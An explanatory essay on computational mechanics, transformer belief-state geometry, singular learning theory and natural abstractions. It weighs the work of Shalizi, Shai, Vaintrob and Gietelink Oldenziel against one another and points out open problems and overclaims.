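Suppose each weather station in a network takes a reading every hour, and a disturbance can travel at most one link per hour. The past light cone of a reading contains that reading and every earlier one that could have influenced it. Its future light cone contains every later reading that it could influence. Shalizi groups together the possible past light cones that give the same probabilities for the future light cone, and each group is a local causal state. Every station then has a state as well as a reading at every hour.

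Each local state is designed as a summary for one station, but Shalizi proves that if you know all the local states at one time, you can predict the entire network as well as anyone could from its full history. He also proves that each state is independent of the earlier states in its past light cone, given those from one step before.

He makes the stronger conjecture that the local causal states form a Markov field in space and time. In a Markov field, each variable is independent of all the others once you know its neighbours on some graph. By the Hammersley–Clifford theorem, most such fields are Gibbs distributions, in which the probability of a configuration depends on a sum of local energy terms. Among distributions with the same averages of those terms, the Gibbs distribution has the greatest entropy.

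Gietelink Oldenziel was interested in the conjecture because, he wrote, a proof would show that two of Wentworth's approaches to abstraction are equivalent. Wentworth's early work relied partly on maximum entropy distributions, one of the topics of his interview in AXRP's episode *15* (2022), while his later work defines abstractions by conditional independence. Local causal states come from conditional independence, so they would connect the two approaches if they also had a Gibbs distribution.

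It would show less than that. On a network with a single station, local causal states are ordinary causal states, which form a Markov chain, and a Markov chain is a Markov field along a line. The golden mean process's causal states form such a chain but aren't natural latents. The theorem in its usual form also requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring. The golden mean process fails this requirement because it can't be in its "after a 0" state twice in a row, and Shalizi proves that local states at neighbouring points restrict each other in general. A Gibbs description may still exist in such cases, but showing that it does needs a separate argument.

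Gietelink Oldenziel was also puzzled that a Markov field uses a graph without arrows, which seemed to him strictly less general than a graph with them. But each kind of graph can express independence relations that the other can't. In the example of the matching cards, the two tosses are independent until you learn whether they match, which a graph with arrows can represent and one without them can't. If four variables form a ring, and each is independent of the one opposite given the two beside it, only the graph without arrows can represent that.

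Another reader of the paper asked which graph the conjecture was about. The question matters because the problem with the matching cards can arise in any network. Two stations that jointly influence a third can become dependent once you know the third's state, so a graph that doesn't link them may give the wrong answer. The reader also noted that Shalizi's supporting argument covers only states at the same time or earlier, while a Markov field in space and time must also account for later neighbours.

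Shalizi calls the argument "not really rigorous". As further evidence, he says researchers had checked a number of discrete systems on regular lattices, and the states formed a Markov field every time. Gietelink Oldenziel didn't know whether anyone had settled the conjecture since. He thought it remarkable that such a basic claim was so hard to prove, and suspected that it might be false in some subtle way. There still seems to be no published proof or counterexample.

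## What theory and experiments on neural networks add

Causal states are states of an ideal predictor, and a trained network may contain nothing like them. In an early test of whether it does, Shai, Marzen and colleagues, including Gietelink Oldenziel, trained small transformers, the kind of network behind large language models, on artificial data whose structure they knew exactly (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024).

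### Belief states

A hidden Markov model moves between states that an observer can't see, and emits a symbol with each move. One of the paper's examples emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, over and over. Suppose you know this but not where in the cycle the model is, so you give each position a probability of one third. Then you see a 1. It was either the fixed 1 or the random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely. So you now give a probability of two thirds to the random bit coming next and one third to the 0. If another 1 follows, that 1 must be the random bit, and you know where in the cycle the model is.

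These probabilities are your belief state. Write it as a row vector η, and let T(x) be the matrix of probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from one state to another. After you see x, your new belief is

η′ = η T(x) / (η T(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator only makes the probabilities add up to one.

A belief state can hold more information than you need to predict the next symbol. If you've seen 01, the random bit must come next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. If you've seen 10, they're also equally likely, because the next symbol is as likely to be the fixed 0 as the fixed 1. But after 01 you also know that the symbol after next will be a 0, which you don't know after 10, so an optimal predictor has to distinguish the two cases.

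### The 2024 experiment

The main test used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C. At each step it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to one of the other two. It then emits the letter for the state it is in 85 per cent of the time. If you draw a triangle in which each corner stands for certainty about one state, and plot every belief an observer could reach, you get a fractal.

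In the forum version of *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai used a network with four layers, four attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 64 numbers. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each position in the text, which every layer reads and adds to. The researchers used linear regression to find a matrix W and a vector c such that b ≈ Wa + c, where a is the list of 64 numbers and b is the correct belief state. The fitted points reproduced the fractal.

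A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the researchers ran several controls. The fractal appeared gradually during training, which rules out the network's initial state as the explanation. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs still recovered the fractal on the other 80 per cent. When the researchers shuffled which belief went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

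Mess3 has a weakness as a test, though, because you can work out the whole belief state from the next-letter probabilities, which the network has to produce anyway. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 + 0.659 × the probability that the process is now in state A, and the same formula holds for B and C.

The paper's other process, RRXOR, avoids this. It emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next symbol. The regression failed on every individual layer, including the final one, but worked when the researchers joined the activations from all the layers. Distances between belief states in the network matched distances between the correct beliefs with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-symbol predictions.

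RRXOR is therefore better evidence than Mess3 that networks track more than the next symbol, but it isn't conclusive, because joining the layers gives the regression several times as many inputs. Reviewing the forum post about 600 days later, Shai regretted leaving RRXOR out and wrote that a team was testing the difference between next-symbol and far-future information more precisely.

The networks were also tiny by current standards, and the processes had only three to five hidden states and two or three symbols. The researchers found belief states but didn't test whether the networks update them by anything like Bayes' rule.

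### Later work at Simplex

Shai and Riechers founded a research organisation, Simplex, to develop these ideas, and in 2025 Piotrowski and colleagues there studied how networks update beliefs. Bayes' rule processes a text one symbol at a time, while an attention layer adds up information from all the earlier positions at once. Piotrowski and colleagues calculated the beliefs you would reach if each earlier symbol could only contribute separately to the sum. For Mess3, these constrained beliefs often form quite different shapes from the full fractal. The network's activations had roughly the predicted shapes just after the first attention layer, and came closer to the full fractal after the next stage of processing. The researchers could see this without fitting the activations to the beliefs, so the result doesn't depend on a flexible regression.

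Another Simplex project concerned processes that need infinitely many hidden states in an ordinary hidden Markov model, but only a few in a more general model that resembles quantum mechanics. Networks trained on data from these processes represented the smaller, more general kind of state. This complicates any attempt to infer a network's concepts from the hidden states behind its data, because infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same data, and the most compact description may not be a hidden Markov model.

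By the time of Shai's review, Simplex had about ten people. They were extending the theory to processes made of several factors and looking for the predicted shapes in large language models.

### Are belief states natural latents?

Wentworth and Lorell published an explainer about the fractal in April 2024. Dalcy, a LessWrong user, thought such shapes might help in studying natural abstractions. If researchers could find them in a network and infer the process that produced them, they could match concepts in a mind to structures in its environment.

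The 2024 paper doesn't test for natural latents, but you can work out whether its two main processes have them. Let X1 be a long past and X2 a long future.

In RRXOR, the causal state is the position in the cycle, plus one more bit partway through a block. All of this can be recovered from the future. For example, if the past ends just after the first random bit, the next two symbols reveal that bit. The causal state is therefore a natural latent, and it contains about 2.25 bits.

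In Mess3, by contrast, the belief state depends on fine details of the past letters, while the future letters give only noisy evidence about which hidden state the process was in. You can't recover the belief state from the future letters, so it isn't a natural latent. Mess3 has no exact natural latent.

The networks learned both. This suggests that training to predict pushes a network towards the optimal predictor's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are natural latents. Shai and colleagues cite follow-up work that found the same belief geometry in recurrent networks, which is some evidence that different architectures converge. But any two systems that predict the same data nearly optimally have to track much the same beliefs. Wentworth and Lorell give a different reason for agreement, and their theorem covers agents with very different latents. A test of their reason would compare networks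 whose other latents differ, and check whether the natural ones translate between them while the rest often don't.

### Can anyone build an epsilon machine for real data?

Dalcy also asked what prevents people from reconstructing epsilon machines from large, noisy datasets. In what is evidently a reply, Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that this is "most likely computationally intractable" in realistic cases, though he didn't know of an exact theorem. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already gives 2.5 billion possible pasts of length two, and you'd have to compare what follows each of them. He therefore prioritized approximate methods that exploit the particular structure and symmetry of real data and networks.

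This affects the belief-state experiments, which depend on knowing the correct beliefs in advance. Shai and colleagues accept that nobody can calculate these beliefs for natural language, and that a language model's residual stream would be too small to hold them all. A large model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet specify which distinctions it would keep. That is the interesting question for natural abstractions, because an abstraction also keeps some information and discards the rest.

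Dalcy was excited by Crutchfield's idea of stacking epsilon machines to get more and more compact descriptions, which "sounds like natural abstractions in its wildest dreams". Gietelink Oldenziel was less enthusiastic, replying that few people had developed the idea, many of its details were vague, and progress probably needed completely different methods. Computational mechanics is mainly a theory of hidden Markov models, and he thought it lacked convenient tools for richer kinds of computation, such as those that need unlimited memory. He added Riechers's counterpoint that you can treat these computations as hidden Markov models with infinitely many states.

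His own hopes were for epsilon transducers, which he called "the most promising lens on agent foundations". An epsilon machine describes a process that runs by itself, while a transducer also takes inputs. Two histories of a transducer therefore count as the same only if they give the same probabilities for future outputs under every possible series of future inputs. A vending machine's history, for example, matters only through its current credit and stock, which determine how it will respond to any coins and button presses. Agents also receive inputs and act on them, so transducers suit them better than a formalism for passive prediction does. But he described the theory as underdeveloped, and his view that it was promising did not rest on a result.

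Another reply to Dalcy's notes argued that any agent that predicts optimally must contain the full structure of belief states. Such an agent must contain the information in that structure, but it need not represent it in a particular form. Shai and colleagues mention a hand-built transformer that predicts RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. If trained networks do represent them linearly, something about training must explain why.

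### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory is about which solutions training favours. In Bayesian learning, you start with a probability distribution over a network's parameters and shift weight towards the settings that fit the data. The free energy of a region of settings is the negative logarithm of the total weight it receives, so a region with lower free energy is more probable. Sumio Watanabe's theory gives an approximation for large amounts of data:

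free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here n is the number of examples, L is the loss per example at the best point in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. The logarithm is natural.

The second term comes from the volume of nearly perfect settings. With n examples, you can't really distinguish settings whose loss is within about 1/n of the best. As ε gets smaller, the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ. Substituting 1/n for ε and taking the negative logarithm gives λ log n. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) makes the same point by saying that regions with more volume have lower free energy.

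Suppose a model has two parameters and its loss above the minimum is w1² + w2². Only one point reaches the minimum, and the settings with a loss within ε of it form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss above the minimum is w1²w2² instead, every point on either axis reaches the minimum, and λ = 1/2. In the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, about 0.08 per cent of settings have a loss within 0.001 of the minimum in the first case, and about 14 per cent do in the second. At n = 1,000, the complexity terms are about 6.9 and 3.5. A smaller correction in Watanabe's full formula lowers the second by 1.9.

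With enough examples, accuracy outweighs simplicity, because nL grows faster than λ log n. If one solution has a loss 0.001 lower than another's but a learning coefficient 1/2 higher, learning favours the simpler solution until there are about 4,200 examples, and the more accurate one after that. Researchers call such a switch a phase transition. In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Gietelink Oldenziel and his co-authors proposed looking for these transitions during training to find out what structure a network has learned.

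In a comment to "Jeremy" (evidently Jeremy Gillen), Gietelink Oldenziel wrote that classical learning theory is flawed because it predicts that neural networks will overfit, and they don't. He called singular learning theory "the correct way to understand this".

He has a good case against one classical tool, the Bayesian information criterion, which adds a penalty of half a log n for every parameter. That penalty is right when the loss curves upwards in every direction, as in the disc example, but it can be far too large when many parameter settings give the same function. His case is weaker against theories that measure how many different patterns a model could fit, because redundant parameters don't add to that number. Those theories give worst-case guarantees, which become useless for networks flexible enough to memorise random labels. The theories then can't rule out overfitting, but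 they don't predict it either.

### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's mathematics but doubts that it describes real networks. The formula holds for a fixed network as the amount of data goes to infinity. In the worst case, the data needed for the formula to be reliable grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters, which is huge in real networks. He therefore calls an argument that the theory is mathematically correct "true but boring" for realistic models.

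He also points out that singularities are fragile. Adding a millionth of w1² + w2² to the loss w1²w2² shrinks the set of perfect settings from two lines to a single point and makes the true learning coefficient λ equal to 1. But at 1,000 examples the change is far too small to matter, and the model still behaves as if λ were 1/2. The singular description is therefore the useful one at this sample size, even though the theorem about infinite data doesn't support it.

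Vaintrob grants that worst cases are often irrelevant in practice, so he gives two examples where he thinks the theory does fail. One is a network that learns modular addition, arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. He argues that the free energy there comes mainly from each neuron drawing its weights at random from a common distribution, and that no singularity controls it. The other is approximating a large matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory works well if some of the matrix's singular values are zero and the rest are clearly larger. In trained networks they tend to fall off gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^−0.4, so the 200th is about three quarters of the 100th and there's no obvious cutoff. He says the theory then gets even the growth rate of the free energy wrong, although he leaves out much of the calculation.

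He thinks that Timaeus and others have made valuable measurements of trained networks, but that these belong to a broader physics of learning and don't confirm the theory of singularities. In another discussion, a supporter of the theory conceded much of this, saying that whether the infinite-data formula is valid is an empirical question, but added that it had worked surprisingly well with fairly little data in a toy model. Judging the formula by experiment seems right, and by that standard "the correct way" looks premature.

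### From learning theory to natural abstractions

Gietelink Oldenziel evidently links the two subjects most directly in a comment under another of Vaintrob's posts, *The generalization phase diagram*. The post is about how large a program must be to reach a given accuracy. In its main example, a program has to recognise ten-letter strings that start with certain prefixes. With an alphabet of 100 letters, there is one prefix of length one, 100 of length two, 10,000 of length three, and so on, and each group accounts for about 1 per cent of all strings. Remembering a single prefix removes one percentage point of error, but removing the next point requires remembering 100 prefixes, and the one after that requires 10,000.

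The comment recasts this as a trade-off between loss and simplicity, with a parameter β that sets their relative weight. It minimises the loss plus β times the entropy, which would favour a single parameter setting with no spread. The entropy needs a minus sign, and β is then a temperature, although the comment calls it an inverse temperature. With those corrections, the idea is standard and sound. The comment then connects it to rate–distortion theory, the study of how many bits you need to describe something to a given accuracy, and mentions "connections with Natural Abstractions/ sufficient statistics and time complexity".

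He doesn't say what the connections are, but one involves summaries of X1 that help predict X2. Each bit of information that such a summary keeps about X1 can provide at most one bit about X2. The shared bit on the cards reaches this limit, while the golden mean process's causal state provides much less information about X2 than it keeps about X1. An exact natural latent exists exactly when some summary captures all the information that X1 and X2 share and keeps no other information about X1.

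This connects natural latents to compression, but connecting them to the learning coefficient would take more work. A colleague at Timaeus has cited the natural abstractions agenda as an example of work on the open problem of why real data has enough structure for anyone to learn from a small sample. Wentworth and Lorell describe a phase change in a physical system as a change in which variables are natural latents, which sounds like the phase transitions in learning theory. Neither the citation nor this similarity proves a connection to the learning coefficient, and Gietelink Oldenziel doesn't seem to have published a theorem that does.

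A proof would have to show that when data has a natural latent, the solutions with the lowest free energy compute it somewhere inside the network. The proof would also have to extend from Bayesian learning to the gradient methods people use for training.

A further difficulty is that the learning coefficient depends on how a network is built. Suppose one model draws a line through the origin with slope w, and another draws one with slope w³, so both can draw exactly the same lines. If the true slope is zero, the first has a learning coefficient of 1/2 and the second has 1/6, so the second is more strongly biased towards the flat line. A natural latent, by contrast, depends only on the data and how you divide it into parts. To connect the two theories, someone would have to show that architectures as different as a brain and a transformer still rank the relevant solutions in the same order.
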